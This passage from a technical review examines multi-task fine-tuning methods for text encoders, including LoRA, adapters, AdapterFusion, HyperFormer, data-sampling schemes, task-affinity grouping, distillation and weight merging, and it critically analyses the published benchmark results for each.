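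Differences on some single tasks are larger than the averages. In BERT-Large, adapters scored 1.8 points below full fine-tuning on MNLI, even though Houlsby and colleagues chose the largest adapter size for it. On their 17 other tasks, the differences ranged from a loss of 4.2 points on detecting spam messages to a gain of 5.2 points on classifying political messages. The spam dataset alone accounts for well over half of the average loss on those 17 tasks.

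LoRA's apparent advantage over full fine-tuning on RoBERTa base comes entirely from RTE, where it scored 86.6 against 78.7. Hu and colleagues started the RTE module from one already trained on MNLI, so that score reflects training on both tasks. On the other seven tasks, the two methods' average scores differ by about 0.1 points.

T5-small, with 60 million weights, lost 2.5 points, while the larger T5-base lost none. A small encoder may have fewer learned features for a module to use.

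LoRA is also harder to tune. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on an encoder that classifies prompts by safety. Over 15 seeds, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA scored 82.6%. Much of this gap may come from tuning, because on the validation data LoRA scored 3.4 points lower at its planned learning rate than at its best one, while full fine-tuning scored 0.2 points lower. LoRA's best learning rate was ten times that of full fine-tuning.

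### Designs that restore sharing

Using a separate module for each task loses the benefit of positive transfer, which is around ten points on RTE. Three designs are meant to recover that benefit, and they differ in which weights the tasks share.

Stickland and Murray (2019), in *BERT and PALs*, shared the encoder itself. They trained all of BERT-base jointly on eight GLUE tasks and placed a small task-specific layer alongside each of its layers:

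next h = LN( h + SA(h) + V_D g(V_E h) )

SA is the encoder's own layer and LN rescales the result. V_E shrinks each token's vector from 768 numbers to 204, g applies attention across the shrunken vectors, and V_D expands them again. Together, these projected attention layers (PALs) for all eight tasks add only 13% to the model's size, partly because each task reuses its own V_E and V_D in all 12 layers.

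AdapterFusion shares finished adapters and has two stages:

1. Train a separate adapter for each task on the frozen encoder.
2. Freeze the adapters as well. For each target task, train a mixer that combines the outputs of all the adapters.

If h is the encoder's vector at some layer and z_1 to z_N are the adapters' outputs, the mixer computes

s_n = softmax over n of (Qh · Kz_n)

output = Σ_n s_n V z_n

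where Q, K and V are trainable matrices. The weights s_n depend on the text, so a model for RTE can rely on the MNLI adapter where that helps. The mixers for small datasets such as RTE and MRPC did in fact put much of their weight on the adapters for MNLI and QQP.

HyperFormer, the method of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, shares a network that produces the adapters. Each task has a learned vector I, and shared matrices turn this vector into the weights of the task's adapter:

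U = W_U I, D = W_D I

Tasks with similar vectors get similar adapters. A compact version, HyperFormer++, uses the same matrices for every layer and covers all eight GLUE tasks while making T5-base only 2% larger.

The next table shows the difference in points from separate, fully fine-tuned models. Pfeiffer and colleagues trained the "joint adapters" together with the whole encoder, following Stickland and Murray. The averages cover different sets of tasks.

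| Design | MNLI | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, plain joint training | −0.6 | +10.2 | +0.3 |
| BERT-base, PALs | −0.3 | +9.6 | +0.8 |
| BERT-base, joint adapters | −1.6 | +12.2 | +0.3 |
| BERT-base, AdapterFusion | +0.2 | +11.4 | +1.8 |
| T5-base, plain joint training | −0.8 | +8.0 | +0.8 |
| T5-base, HyperFormer++ | −0.8 | +8.0 | +1.8 |

All of these designs keep the large gain on RTE, but only AdapterFusion avoids a loss on MNLI. It is also the only design in which no task updates weights that another task uses. The joint adapters have private modules for every task but still lose accuracy on MNLI, presumably because all the tasks update the shared encoder.

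Without RTE, plain joint training scored 0.9 points below separate models on average, and adding PALs recovered about 70% of that gap. The attention inside PALs may not matter much, since a version with a plain low-rank layer in the same place, an early relative of LoRA, averaged 81.9 on the development sets, against 81.7 for PALs and 80.7 for plain joint training. Changing how often each task was sampled during training raised the plain model's score by 1.5 points, more than either kind of module did.

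AdapterFusion's gain over separate adapters averages 1.3 points, and three small datasets (RTE, MRPC and CB) account for more than 80% of it. CB, an entailment dataset, has fewer than 60 validation examples. The other 13 datasets gained about 0.3 points each. The method also loses much of the memory saving that adapters provide. If the matrices Q, K and V each have 768 rows and columns, the mixer for one target task has 21 million weights in BERT-base, so mixers for eight tasks would be larger than the encoder. Every text also has to pass through all the adapters.

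HyperFormer++ beat plain joint training of T5-base by one point, and CoLA accounts for 0.8 of that point. Separate adapters had already raised CoLA by nearly five points over full fine-tuning, so part of HyperFormer++'s gain probably comes from freezing the encoder rather than from sharing the generator. The smaller tasks also had small test sets, because the researchers had to split their GLUE validation data in half. On RTE, eight points is about 11 sentence pairs. *HyperPrompt* (2022), which uses a shared network to generate task-specific prompts for the attention layers, reports better results than HyperFormer++ on GLUE and SuperGLUE.

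### One LoRA module for four tasks in turn

Pandey also tested whether LoRA reduces forgetting when tasks share a module, using the four-task sequence from the EWC test (RTE, MRPC, CoLA, SST-2). Over five seeds, training one rank-8 module on all four tasks in sequence led to average forgetting of 0.6%, compared with 19.9% for full fine-tuning. However, full fine-tuning had higher final accuracy, at 64.5% against 59.5%.

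LoRA may have forgotten less because it had learned less. Average accuracy just after training on each task follows from the two published figures. With T tasks, it is

accuracy when learned = final accuracy + forgetting × (T − 1)/T

The table compares the result with the score of a baseline that always predicts the most common label in each validation set.

| Run | When learned | Final | Forgetting | Most common label |
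|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, full fine-tuning | 79.4 | 64.5 | 19.9 | 60.3 |
| BERT, LoRA | 60.0 | 59.5 | 0.6 | 60.3 |
| RoBERTa, full fine-tuning | 83.0 | 64.8 | 24.2 | 60.3 |
| RoBERTa, LoRA | 60.6 | 59.3 | 1.7 | 60.3 |
| BERT, LoRA, six tasks | 58.5 | 53.8 | 5.6 | 58.0 |

On average, the LoRA models did no better than always guessing the same class, even immediately after training. They may have learned a little on individual tasks, since BERT's accuracy on RTE later fell by 3.3 points. But they learned less than a new head on a frozen encoder can. Pfeiffer and colleagues trained only the head on BERT-base and got 61.4% on RTE, 71.9% on MRPC and 85.2% on SST-2, though they used far more SST-2 data than the 2,000 sentences in Pandey's runs.

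The learning rate is the likely reason. Pandey trained both methods with a learning rate of 0.00002 for three passes over the data. Those settings are normal for full fine-tuning, but Hu and colleagues trained LoRA on RoBERTa-base at rates 20 to 25 times as high and for 25 to 80 passes.

LoRA needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning because its update to the weights is a product of two matrices, B and A. Suppose a single weight is w0 + ba, with a = 0.1 and b = 0. The Adam optimiser moves each trained weight by roughly the learning rate, so at a rate of 0.00002, one step changes an ordinary weight by about 0.00002. The same step on b changes the product by only about 0.000002. The real ratio depends on the rank, the scaling constant and the starting values of A, but a rate that suits full fine-tuning can easily be too low for LoRA.

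### A shared head and a 36-point drop

Pandey doesn't specify whether each task had its own head, but the weight counts suggest that all the tasks shared one. The LoRA runs had about 296,000 trainable weights. The LoRA module has 294,912, and one two-label head with its constant terms adds 1,538, making 296,450. Four heads would make it about 301,000. The counts for the smaller modules in the study also fit one head.

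If so, the tasks reused the same two outputs for unrelated labels. The output that meant "paraphrase" for MRPC would later have meant "grammatical" for CoLA and "positive" for SST-2. Some of the 19.9% forgetting under full fine-tuning would come from sharing the head and would disappear if each task had its own.

A shared head could also explain LoRA's results when Pandey added QNLI and WNLI to the sequence. Average forgetting was still only 5.6%, but MRPC lost about 36 points, so the other four earlier tasks must have gained about two points on average. In MRPC's validation set, 68.4% of the pairs are paraphrases. A model that switches from always answering "paraphrase" to always answering "not a paraphrase" therefore drops 36.8 points, from 68.4% to 31.6%. In Pandey's three runs, MRPC fell by 35.8 to 37.5 points.

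The drop appeared as soon as QNLI training began. In the usual numbering of GLUE's labels, a matching pair has label 0 in QNLI and label 1 in MRPC, so training on QNLI could well have flipped the module's answer on MRPC. The drop would then not be a loss of knowledge about paraphrases, which the module did not have.

### Does freezing prevent forgetting?

Pandey froze more and more of BERT over a series of runs, using three seeds and the same four tasks. Based on the results, Pandey attributes LoRA's low forgetting to the frozen encoder rather than the low rank.

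| Trainable part, besides the head | Trainable weights | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Last two layers | 14.8 million | 14.8% |
| Last layer | 7.7 million | 13.2% |
| Last layer without its attention | 5.3 million | 5.2% |
| No encoder layers | 592,000 | 3.1% |
| LoRA in the last layer | 26,000 | 2.9% |
| LoRA in the last two layers | 51,000 | 2.9% |
| LoRA in all layers | 296,000 | 2.6% |

Forgetting falls sharply once about 95% of the weights are frozen, with or without LoRA. This is evidence against the idea that low rank especially protects against forgetting. But the table gives no accuracies, so the versions with low forgetting may simply have learned little, as the main LoRA runs did.

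Pandey also reports that different tasks' average vectors point in more similar directions when the network is frozen (a similarity of 0.999 in GPT-2) than after full fine-tuning (0.894), although the vectors would also be more similar if the network had barely changed.

A fair test would compare the methods after they have learned the same amount. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports such a comparison for the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B on four sets of exam and commonsense questions, and LoRA did not reduce forgetting. The fully fine-tuned model learned 549 questions and forgot 703, while the LoRA model learned 551 and forgot 705.

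Learning rates may explain why earlier work found otherwise. Biderman and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, using the best learning rate for each, and concluded that LoRA learns less and forgets less. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduces this result with GPT-2 when it chooses learning rates the same way. But it also finds that lowering the learning rate makes full fine-tuning learn less and forget less, and that across learning rates, some fully fine-tuned version always learns more and forgets less than LoRA.

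The strongest result in LoRA's favour comes from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026), full fine-tuning on satellite images reached 97.2% accuracy and LoRA reached 95.2%. The fully fine-tuned model kept 41% of its accuracy on a general image dataset, while the LoRA model kept 86%. Even at the lowest of the four learning rates tested, full fine-tuning kept only 55%. On traffic signs, LoRA kept 67% and full fine-tuning kept 7%, but LoRA was 14 points less accurate on the new task.

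All three studies measure the loss of abilities that a model had before fine-tuning. None of them trains a text encoder on several classification tasks in turn, so it remains open whether a well-tuned LoRA module would forget less in that setting. The question matters little if the task is known at test time, because each task can then have its own module. Eight modules for BERT-base have about 2.4 million weights in total and take up less than 10 megabytes.

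### Names against meanings in a small encoder

Separate LoRA modules can also help when the encoder itself is still being trained. *Multi-Task Pre-Finetuning of Lightweight Transformer Encoders for Text Classification and NER* tests this on named entity recognition and text classification. The two tasks place opposite demands on an encoder, and pre-finetuning MiniLM for either one made it worse at the other.

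The sentences "Apple sued Samsung" and "Shell sued BP" both have the pattern company, verb, company. An encoder can do well at entity recognition, which labels each token, by giving all companies similar vectors. But a topic classifier has to tell technology from energy, so it requires technology companies to have different vectors from energy companies. Within a sentence, entity recognition requires different vectors for "Apple" and "sued", while the topic classifier does not, because it uses only the average of the token vectors.

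Samsung's researchers replaced the names in news sentences with random names of the same type and compared each sentence's vector before and after the change. The two vectors grew more alike as entity training went on. During classification training, the vectors of the tokens within each sentence grew more alike instead.

Averaging may be one reason for the second effect. If a text's vector is v = (1/n) Σ h_i, then the gradient for each token's vector is

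∂L/∂h_i = (1/n) ∂L/∂v

which is the same for every token. Each step therefore pushes all the tokens of a text in the same direction.

To reduce the conflict, the researchers added two sets of LoRA modules to the encoder's last two layers, one for entity recognition and one for classification. Training on each kind of task updated the encoder and only the modules for that kind of task. The table gives MiniLM's average scores on 5 entity datasets and 16 classification datasets.

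| Pre-finetuning of MiniLM | Entities | Classification | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 55.1 | 65.8 |
| Frozen encoder, separate LoRA in all layers | 76.6 | 62.4 | 69.5 |
| Joint, no modules | 76.4 | 63.6 | 70.0 |
| Joint, separate LoRA in the last two layers | 77.1 | 63.9 | 70.5 |
| Two separate encoders | 77.1 | 63.9 | 70.5 |

With the modules, one encoder performed as well as two. The result for DistilBERT was nearly the same, with its score rising from 70.6 to 71.0, compared with 71.1 for two encoders. Freezing the encoder also prevented interference but lowered the score by a point, so MiniLM needed larger changes than small modules allowed.

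The modules closed a gap of only half a point, and the tables don't include the variation between seeds. The researchers also didn't test a single shared LoRA module of the same total size, so some of the gain could come from the extra weights. The token-vector explanation seems sound for entity recognition and classification, but it doesn't apply to sentiment and topic, which both use one vector for the whole text.

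### Sharing LoRA among 15 tasks or more

In *Scalable Multi-Task Low-Rank Model Adaptation*, Tian, Ledent and Sun (2026) studied how shared LoRA designs perform as the number of tasks grows, using vision models and the language model LLaMA-2-7B. In the most striking result, accuracy on DOTA, a collection of aerial images, fell from 88.2% with 5 tasks to 2.0% with 15.

That collapse comes from averaging the tasks' modules with equal weights, a crude form of merging, and the number of tasks alone doesn't cause it. HydraLoRA, an earlier design, shares the matrix A among all tasks and keeps several matrices B_i. A small network called a router reads each input and decides how much each one counts:

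output = f(x) + Σ_i π_i(x) B_i A x

Here f is the frozen model and π_i(x) is the weight the router assigns. HydraLoRA scored 18.0% on the 15 DOTA tasks with equal weights and 89.0% with a trained router.

Tian and colleagues' own method, mtLoRA, makes three changes to HydraLoRA. It places each module alongside a whole attention or feed-forward block, much as PALs do, rather than inside the block's matrices. It lets the router give different parts of a vector different weights. Finally, it discourages overlap between the tasks' B matrices, but only in their weaker directions, because the strongest directions seem to hold knowledge the tasks share.

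| Benchmark | Tasks | LoRA without multi-task training | HydraLoRA | mtLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOTA (aerial images) | 15 | 94.5 | 89.0 | 91.0 |
| iNat2018 (photographs of species) | 25 | 87.0 | 78.3 | 81.5 |
| Dolly-15k (written instructions) | 16 | 45.5 | 41.6 | 44.5 |

The new placement contributes most of the improvement, about two points on average, with half the trainable weights. Tian and colleagues attribute this to less gradient conflict, but their measurements are inconsistent. The average cosine between tasks' gradients rose from −0.054 to −0.013 in one test and fell from 0.579 to 0.540 in another that measured each layer separately, yet they count both changes as less conflict. In the first test, the cosines also varied between pairs of tasks by about 0.2, far more than the average changed.

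Even with these changes, sharing lowered scores by 1 to 5.5 points compared with LoRA without multi-task training. None of the benchmarks tests a BERT-like encoder on text classification, and the 16 "tasks" in Dolly-15k are groups of similar instructions that a clustering algorithm found. Still, sharing also lowered scores in the smaller experiments on GLUE. Khan's shared module for eight tasks and the shared module for three tasks that Ortho-LoRA tries to improve each lost about 1.5 points. A router is useful when an input's task is unknown, but otherwise the program can load that task's own module.

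## Tests of task choice, data mixing and model merging

A shared encoder can lose accuracy because it trained on too much of one dataset and too little of another. Changing the proportions adds no weights and has raised average GLUE scores by more than a point. Choosing which tasks to train together can also help, but the methods that use little compute to predict which tasks will train well together are unreliable. Merging separately trained models avoids joint training, but its effect on accuracy varies a lot between models.

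### Sampling by dataset size

Joint training usually draws each batch from one dataset. Most sampling schemes are versions of one formula for the probability of drawing dataset i:

p_i = N_i^α / Σ_k N_k^α

Task i is sampled with probability proportional to N_i^α, where N_i is its number of training examples. Sampling is proportional to size when α = 1, proportional to the square root of size when α = 0.5, and uniform across tasks when α = 0. MNLI has about 158 times as many examples as RTE, so proportional sampling draws MNLI about 158 times as often as RTE, and square-root sampling about 12.6 times as often.

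Stickland and Murray compared these schemes on BERT-base with eight GLUE tasks, training for 60,000 batches of 32 examples. They also introduced annealed sampling, which lowers α as training goes on:

α = 1 − 0.8 (e − 1) / (E − 1)

Here e counts stretches of 2,400 batches, and E is the total, 25. Sampling starts proportional and ends at α = 0.2, where MNLI comes up less than three times as often as RTE.

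The table gives the average development score of an encoder that shares all its weights across tasks except the final output weights. The numbers of passes over the data follow from the formula and the dataset sizes.

| Sampling | Passes over MNLI | Passes over RTE | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 2.0 | 2 | 79.2 |
| Square root | 1.5 | 18 | 80.6 |
| Annealed | 1.6 | 18 | 80.7 |
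| Uniform | 0.6 | 96 | – |

Proportional sampling gives RTE only about 160 of the 60,000 batches, an average of 380 batches apart, and Stickland and Murray warn that long stretches on other tasks lead to interference. With uniform sampling, the encoder goes through RTE's 2,500 examples 96 times, enough to memorise them, and never sees about 40% of MNLI. Stickland and Murray give no score for uniform sampling, but they found that cycling through the tasks in a fixed order, which produces the same proportions, was consistently worse. Equal sampling also badly hurt MNLI performance in the DistilRoBERTa study by Weller and colleagues.

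Annealed and square-root sampling use nearly the same total amount of RTE data, so annealing mostly changes when the encoder sees it. The timing made no clear difference to the fully shared encoder, given the annealed score's standard error of 0.3 points. With PALs added, annealing scored 81.7 and square-root sampling 81.0, so the timing may matter a little. Annealing also made results vary more between seeds.

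Better sampling proportions did not remove all of the loss from sharing a model. The plain joint model that scored 0.9 points below separate models outside RTE already used annealed sampling. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced T5, reports a similar result. It writes the exponent as 1/T and found that T = 2, the square root, worked best in most cases. Multi-task training still averaged 81.4 on GLUE, while pre-training followed by separate fine-tuning averaged 83.3. The paper also tried proportional sampling with a cap on the size of the largest datasets. Most tasks had a cap that worked best for them, which is a problem when all tasks must share one mix.

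The best way to weight datasets by size also depends on which datasets are combined. *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?* (2018) compared sampling in proportion to dataset size with sampling by the logarithm of size, which draws MNLI about 1.6 times as often as RTE. On all of GLUE, proportional sampling scored higher, 69.8 to 68.8. On three smaller sets of GLUE tasks, logarithmic sampling scored 2.3 points higher, 0.2 lower and 5.4 lower than proportional sampling. *BAM! Born-Again Multi-Task Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, whose joint model lost almost no performance, used an exponent of 0.75 on dataset size, so it drew MNLI about 45 times as often as RTE.

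### Loss weights

Instead of drawing a small dataset more often, one can multiply its loss by a weight w_i. The average update is then

Σ_i p_i w_i g_i

where g_i is the gradient of task i. Proportional sampling with weights of 1/N_i therefore gives every dataset the same average influence as uniform sampling does. Wang and colleagues trained their original GLUE baselines this way and found that the weights improved overall performance.

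The two methods give each task the same influence only on average. With these weights, the encoder trains on other tasks for hundreds of batches and then takes a step on RTE with 158 times the weight of a step on MNLI. Uniform sampling spreads the same influence over many small steps. In *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?*, three ways of weighting the losses changed the GLUE average by at most 0.4 points, less than the one-point difference between the two sampling schemes.

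### Sampling by current shortfall

Dataset size is a crude guide to how much training a task needs. A large dataset can be easy, and a small one can be nearly finished after a few passes. In 2020 Ananth Gottumukkala and colleagues proposed dynamic sampling, which measures the need during training. Let s(i) be the single-task baseline and m(i) the shared model's current score on held-out data. Then

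p_i = (s(i) − m(i)) / Σ_k (s(k) − m(k))

If MNLI is 8 points short of its baseline and RTE is 2 points short, MNLI gets 80% of the next batches. The program recalculates the shares at each evaluation.

Gottumukkala and colleagues developed dynamic sampling for reading comprehension, where they found it the best of the main approaches. Weller and colleagues reimplemented those approaches for pairs of GLUE tasks. Dynamic sampling again worked best in their initial tests, so they used it for all their pairwise joint training.

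*Single-dataset Experts for Multi-dataset Question Answering* (2021) later found no benefit from dynamic sampling, which averaged 81.4 over six datasets, compared with 81.6 for roughly equal sampling and 80.5 for separate models. This version sampled each dataset in inverse proportion to its current accuracy rather than by its distance from a baseline. With final scores between 71 and 91, that rule would draw the hardest dataset only about 1.3 times as often as the easiest, so it hardly differs from equal sampling.

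When tasks conflict, the shared encoder may never reach the baseline on one of them, and the shortfall rule will keep giving that task batches that could go to the others. *Turning Tables* (2021) describes this problem for tasks that are slow to learn and proposes momentum sampling, which draws each task in proportion to how fast it is improving. RTE, a GLUE task, has the reverse problem, since joint training often lifts it some ten points above its baseline. A rule that treats this as a shortfall of zero would stop sampling RTE, although more training might still help. The shortfall rule also requires training a separate model for every task first to get the baselines.

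### Finding partners by training on pairs

No sampling scheme helps much if a task is a poor fit for the others. The alternative is to split the tasks into groups and train one encoder per group, which gives up some of the memory saving. Eight tasks allow 255 possible groups, far too many to try, so researchers estimate task affinity, a score for how much one task helps another.

The direct way to test whether one task helps another is to train on pairs. Tu Vu and colleagues (2020) mapped transfer among 33 language tasks by fine-tuning on one task and then on another. A full map of 33 tasks covers 1,056 ordered pairs. They also used vectors that describe each task to predict which tasks would pair well. *From Transfer Probes to Expert Grouping* (Wu, 2026) reports that Vu and colleagues found a source task can help even when it looks unlike the target.

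However, how well tasks transfer in sequence may be a poor predictor of how well they train jointly. Wu cites a 2020 study by Trevor Standley and colleagues, which compared sequential transfer with joint training in four computer vision settings and found correlations between −0.24 and −0.12. The size rule supports the same conclusion for text, since whether a pair of GLUE datasets does better jointly or in sequence depends largely on which one is bigger.

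### The effect of one step on another task's loss

Christopher Fifty and colleagues (2021) estimated affinity during a single joint training run. Their method, Task Affinity Grouping (TAG), takes a trial step on task i and checks how much the loss on task j changes. For a small step of size h, the relative fall in loss is

[L_j(θ) − L_j(θ − h g_i)] / L_j(θ) ≈ h (g_i · g_j) / L_j(θ)

The affinity is the dot product from the gradient studies, multiplied by the step size and divided by task j's current loss. With a dot product of −0.5, a step of 0.1 and a loss of 0.5, the affinity is −0.1, so the step raises task j's loss by about 10%. The method averages these scores over training and searches for the task groups with the highest totals.

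Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka (2026), in *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning*, compared such scores with the measured gains from training pairs of tasks jointly. TAG's scores had correlations of 0.10 to 0.43 with the gains on four collections of tasks (face attributes, temperature series, molecules and bus ridership). Their own version calculates affinity from gradients that training already computes, without trial steps, and had correlations of 0.32 to 0.47. Even the highest of these correlations explains less than a quarter of the variation in gains. Mueller and colleagues similarly found that gradient conflict is a poor predictor of test accuracy.

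Correcting the affinity scores with a few measured results helps more. Ayman and colleagues trained jointly on each of ten task groups, then fitted a model that adjusts the scores to match the measured gains. For new groups, its predictions had correlations of 0.45 to 0.84 with the actual gains. When they divided nine face attributes into four groups, the total error was 49.4, compared with 49.9 for TAG's groups and 48.4 for the best possible grouping. They also report losses up to 7.4% lower than with PCGrad, but their method used four networks and PCGrad used one.

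### Surrogate models

Pairs and single steps both ignore how a whole group behaves. Li, Nguyen and Zhang (2023), in *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models*, start from groups instead. For one target task, the method works as follows:

1. Draw random sets of source tasks, each of the same size.
2. Train a joint model on each set plus the target, and record the target's loss f(S).
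3. Fit a relevance score θ_i for each source task, so that the sum of the scores in a set comes as close as possible to f(S).
4. Keep the source tasks whose score is below a threshold, and train the final model on those and the target.

Suppose the target's loss is 0.5 with tasks A and B, 0.7 with A and C, and 0.8 with B and C. The scores that add up to these losses are 0.2 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.5 for C, so C is the first task to drop. The scores only rank the source tasks, so to detect negative transfer, the researchers compare a set's predicted loss with the loss of a model trained on the target alone. They classified sets as helpful or harmful with an F1 score of about 0.8.

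The number of training runs grows in proportion to the number of source tasks, with up to eight runs per task. For a dataset with 33 sources, the procedure took 38 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 2 hours for plain joint training. Using 40% of the data and a fifth of the passes cut the 38 hours to 2.9 and lowered the final F1 score only from 61.2 to 60.8.

The largest gains on text come from a setting in which each "task" is a rule that automatically labels the same texts, sometimes wrongly. On five text classification datasets, BERT-base averaged 71.9 with plain joint training and 78.3 with selected sources, while selection by TAG's scores gave 74.9. Dropping a bad rule removes wrong labels, so these gains don't show that separating distinct tasks such as grammar and sentiment would help as much.

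A second test used 25 real datasets from GLUE and three other collections. Training on all of them together did worse than training on the target alone for CoLA and for WSC, a pronoun dataset. Selection beat single-task training by an average of 5.5 points over five targets, and beat TAG by about 2. It usually kept only three or four of the 24 other datasets. All five targets were small and each got its own encoder, so the result is much more useful to someone with a single small dataset than to someone who wants one model for all 25.

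### Estimating fine-tuning from gradients

Li, Sharma and Zhang (2024), in *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity*, avoid most of the training runs. Their method, Grad-TAG, trains one model on all tasks and then assumes that further fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly. In that case the model's output h is nearly linear in the change:

h(θ) ≈ h(θ0) + ∇h(θ0) · (θ − θ0)

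Fine-tuning on any combination of tasks then becomes logistic regression, with each example's gradient as its features. A random projection shrinks the gradient to a few hundred numbers, so a processor can solve the regression in seconds. The affinity of two tasks is the average estimated result over random sets of tasks that contain both. A clustering algorithm groups the tasks by affinity.

On text classification with T5-base, models trained on the resulting groups beat separate models by 1.9% and matched the best earlier method with about 1/48 of the computation. The 100 tasks in this test were all instructions for RTE, so they probably had much more in common than eight GLUE tasks do.

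The newest version is a better test for classification. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-3-8B and ten language-understanding datasets, including RTE. It first compared training on pairs of tasks with training on one task. Pairs did worse in 20 of 45 cases with full fine-tuning, 27 with LoRA and 33 with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen model at four bits per weight. If pairing made no difference, noise alone would put about half of the 45 pairs below the baseline, so the 20 cases are no sign of negative transfer, but the 33 probably are.

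Next, they split the ten tasks into three groups and trained one QLoRA module per group. They then added a fourth module to correct the group with the highest loss, and combined the outputs.

| Method | Average accuracy | Training operations (10¹⁸) | Memory in use (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared QLoRA module | 78.6 | 4.3 | 12.6 |
| Shared module, then re-tuned for each task | 89.4 | 8.6 | 39.1 |
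| Groups chosen by TAG | 88.1 | 43 | 21.4 |
| Groups chosen from gradients | 88.6 | 4.7 | 21.4 |

Some of the ten-point gain over one shared module may come from having four modules instead of one. The shared module may also have trained badly, since it scored only 55.1% on Winogrande, against 82.0% with groups. Winogrande has two options per question, so 55.1% is barely better than guessing. The table has no results for separate models or random groups, and without random groups it can't show that the choice of groups mattered.

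The accuracy of the estimates is also less impressive than it sounds, because they fall within 5% of the true results but have a correlation of at most 0.6 with them. Estimates can have small errors and still correlate weakly with the true results when those results lie close together. For example, if every combination of tasks scores between 78% and 82%, a method that always predicts 80% is never off by more than 3%, but it is no help in choosing a combination.

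### An uninformed grouping as a control

Wu's experiment included the kind of control that these studies lack. Wu trained LoRA modules for a 2-billion-parameter language model on seven data sources, covering five areas of mathematics and two kinds of programming problem. The seven sources had to share four modules. To decide how to group them, Wu first trained a fresh module on each source and measured how accuracy changed on all seven. These measurements suggested a different grouping from the obvious one by subject, and a model fitted to the measurements predicted that the suggested grouping would do 2.0 points better.

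It ended up 2.4 points behind. An uninformed plan, which split every source evenly among the modules and answered all questions with just one module, differed from the measured grouping by only 0.1 points (95% interval −1.3 to 1.5). The individual measurements were unreliable to begin with, since none of the 49 effects of one source on another passed a strict significance test in both repetitions.

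The experiment had one training run per plan and no classification tasks, and the final modules started from a different state than those Wu had measured. But *ExT5* reported a similar result with labelled language tasks, where families chosen for good transfer did no better than a random choice. For a handful of classification datasets, training a few plausible groups and comparing them with random groups of the same size seems wiser than relying on an affinity score.

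### Learning from single-task teachers

Distillation trains separate models first and then uses their predictions to teach one shared model. For a text with correct label y, suppose the single-task teacher gives label c a probability of q(c) and the shared model, or student, gives it p(c). The student minimises

λ [−log p(y)] + (1 − λ) [−Σ_c q(c) log p(c)]

The first part is the ordinary loss, and the second rewards agreement with the teacher. A teacher that gives a lukewarm film review a 60% chance of being positive gives the student more information than the label "positive" alone.

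Distillation may also reduce the competition for shared weights. With the ordinary loss, the gradient for a label's score is p − y, where p is the student's probability for that label and y is 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise. A student that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 is therefore still pushed towards 1. With distillation, the gradient is p − q, where q is the teacher's probability. If q is also 0.9, the gradient is zero and the example doesn't change the encoder. Distillation doesn't help when no setting of the shared weights can match all the teachers at once.

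Distillation requires one extra fine-tuned model per task, which can be deleted once it has labelled the training data. For MNLI, the stored predictions are three numbers per example. BAM used distillation on GLUE, but its joint model trained without distillation had very little negative transfer to repair.

### Merging weights

Merging skips joint training. Let θ0 be the pre-trained weights and θ_i the weights after fine-tuning on task i. The task vector is the difference:

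τ_i = θ_i − θ0

Task arithmetic adds the task vectors of all the tasks to the original model, with a scaling factor λ:

θ_merged = θ0 + λ Σ_i τ_i

With N tasks and λ = 1/N, this is a plain average of the models. Merging produces a single encoder of the original size, so one pass over a text can serve all the heads. The teams that fine-tune the models also don't have to pool their data, which matters if some of it is confidential.

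Averaging task vectors can't account for how much each weight change matters to a task, because a task vector contains only the change itself. In the one-weight model, starting from t = 0, the task vectors are 1 and −1, and their average leaves t at 0, where each task has a loss of 0.5. Joint training gives the same result, but only because both losses curve equally. If task 1's loss curved ten times as sharply, joint training would settle at t = 0.82 with a total loss of 1.8, while averaging would still give t = 0, with a total loss of 5.5.

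TIES tries to limit the damage when task vectors disagree. It first drops the smallest changes in each vector. For each weight it then picks the sign with the larger total, and it averages only the changes with that sign. Here is an example with three weights, keeping the two largest changes per task:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Task 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
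| Plain average | 0.55 | 0.25 | −0.2 |
| TIES | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.8 |

For the first two weights, TIES keeps the full change, which averaging would shrink. The tasks change the third weight in opposite directions, and TIES keeps the change from task 2.

All the merged models have to start from the same pre-trained weights. Two networks trained from different random weights can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, so averaging them would mix unrelated units. The classification heads also have to stay separate, since a head with two labels and a head with four have different shapes. Each head was trained on its own encoder's output vectors, and merging changes those vectors. Retraining the heads may therefore recover some of the lost accuracy, as it did in the probing studies, but this requires labelled data from each task.

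When merging LoRA modules, one should average their updates, which are the products BA, rather than average B and A separately. For example, if B and A are single numbers, B = 1 and A = 2 give the same update, 2, as B = −1 and A = −2. Averaging the products gives 2, but averaging the factors first makes both of them 0, so the merged update is 0.

### What merging costs

*Tensorized Clustered LoRA Merging for Multi-Task Interference* (Su, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compares merging methods on two generative models, Phi-3 (3 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). The merged models were tested on ten commonsense, question-answering, coding and reasoning benchmarks that were not used for training.

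| Method | Phi-3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.6 | 59.5 |
| One LoRA module trained jointly | 65.4 | 63.1 |
| Plain average | 67.2 | 61.9 |
| Task arithmetic | 67.2 | 61.8 |
| TIES | 66.9 | 62.9 |
| Clustered modules | 68.9 | 64.9 |
| Clustered modules, factored together | 69.1 | 65.0 |

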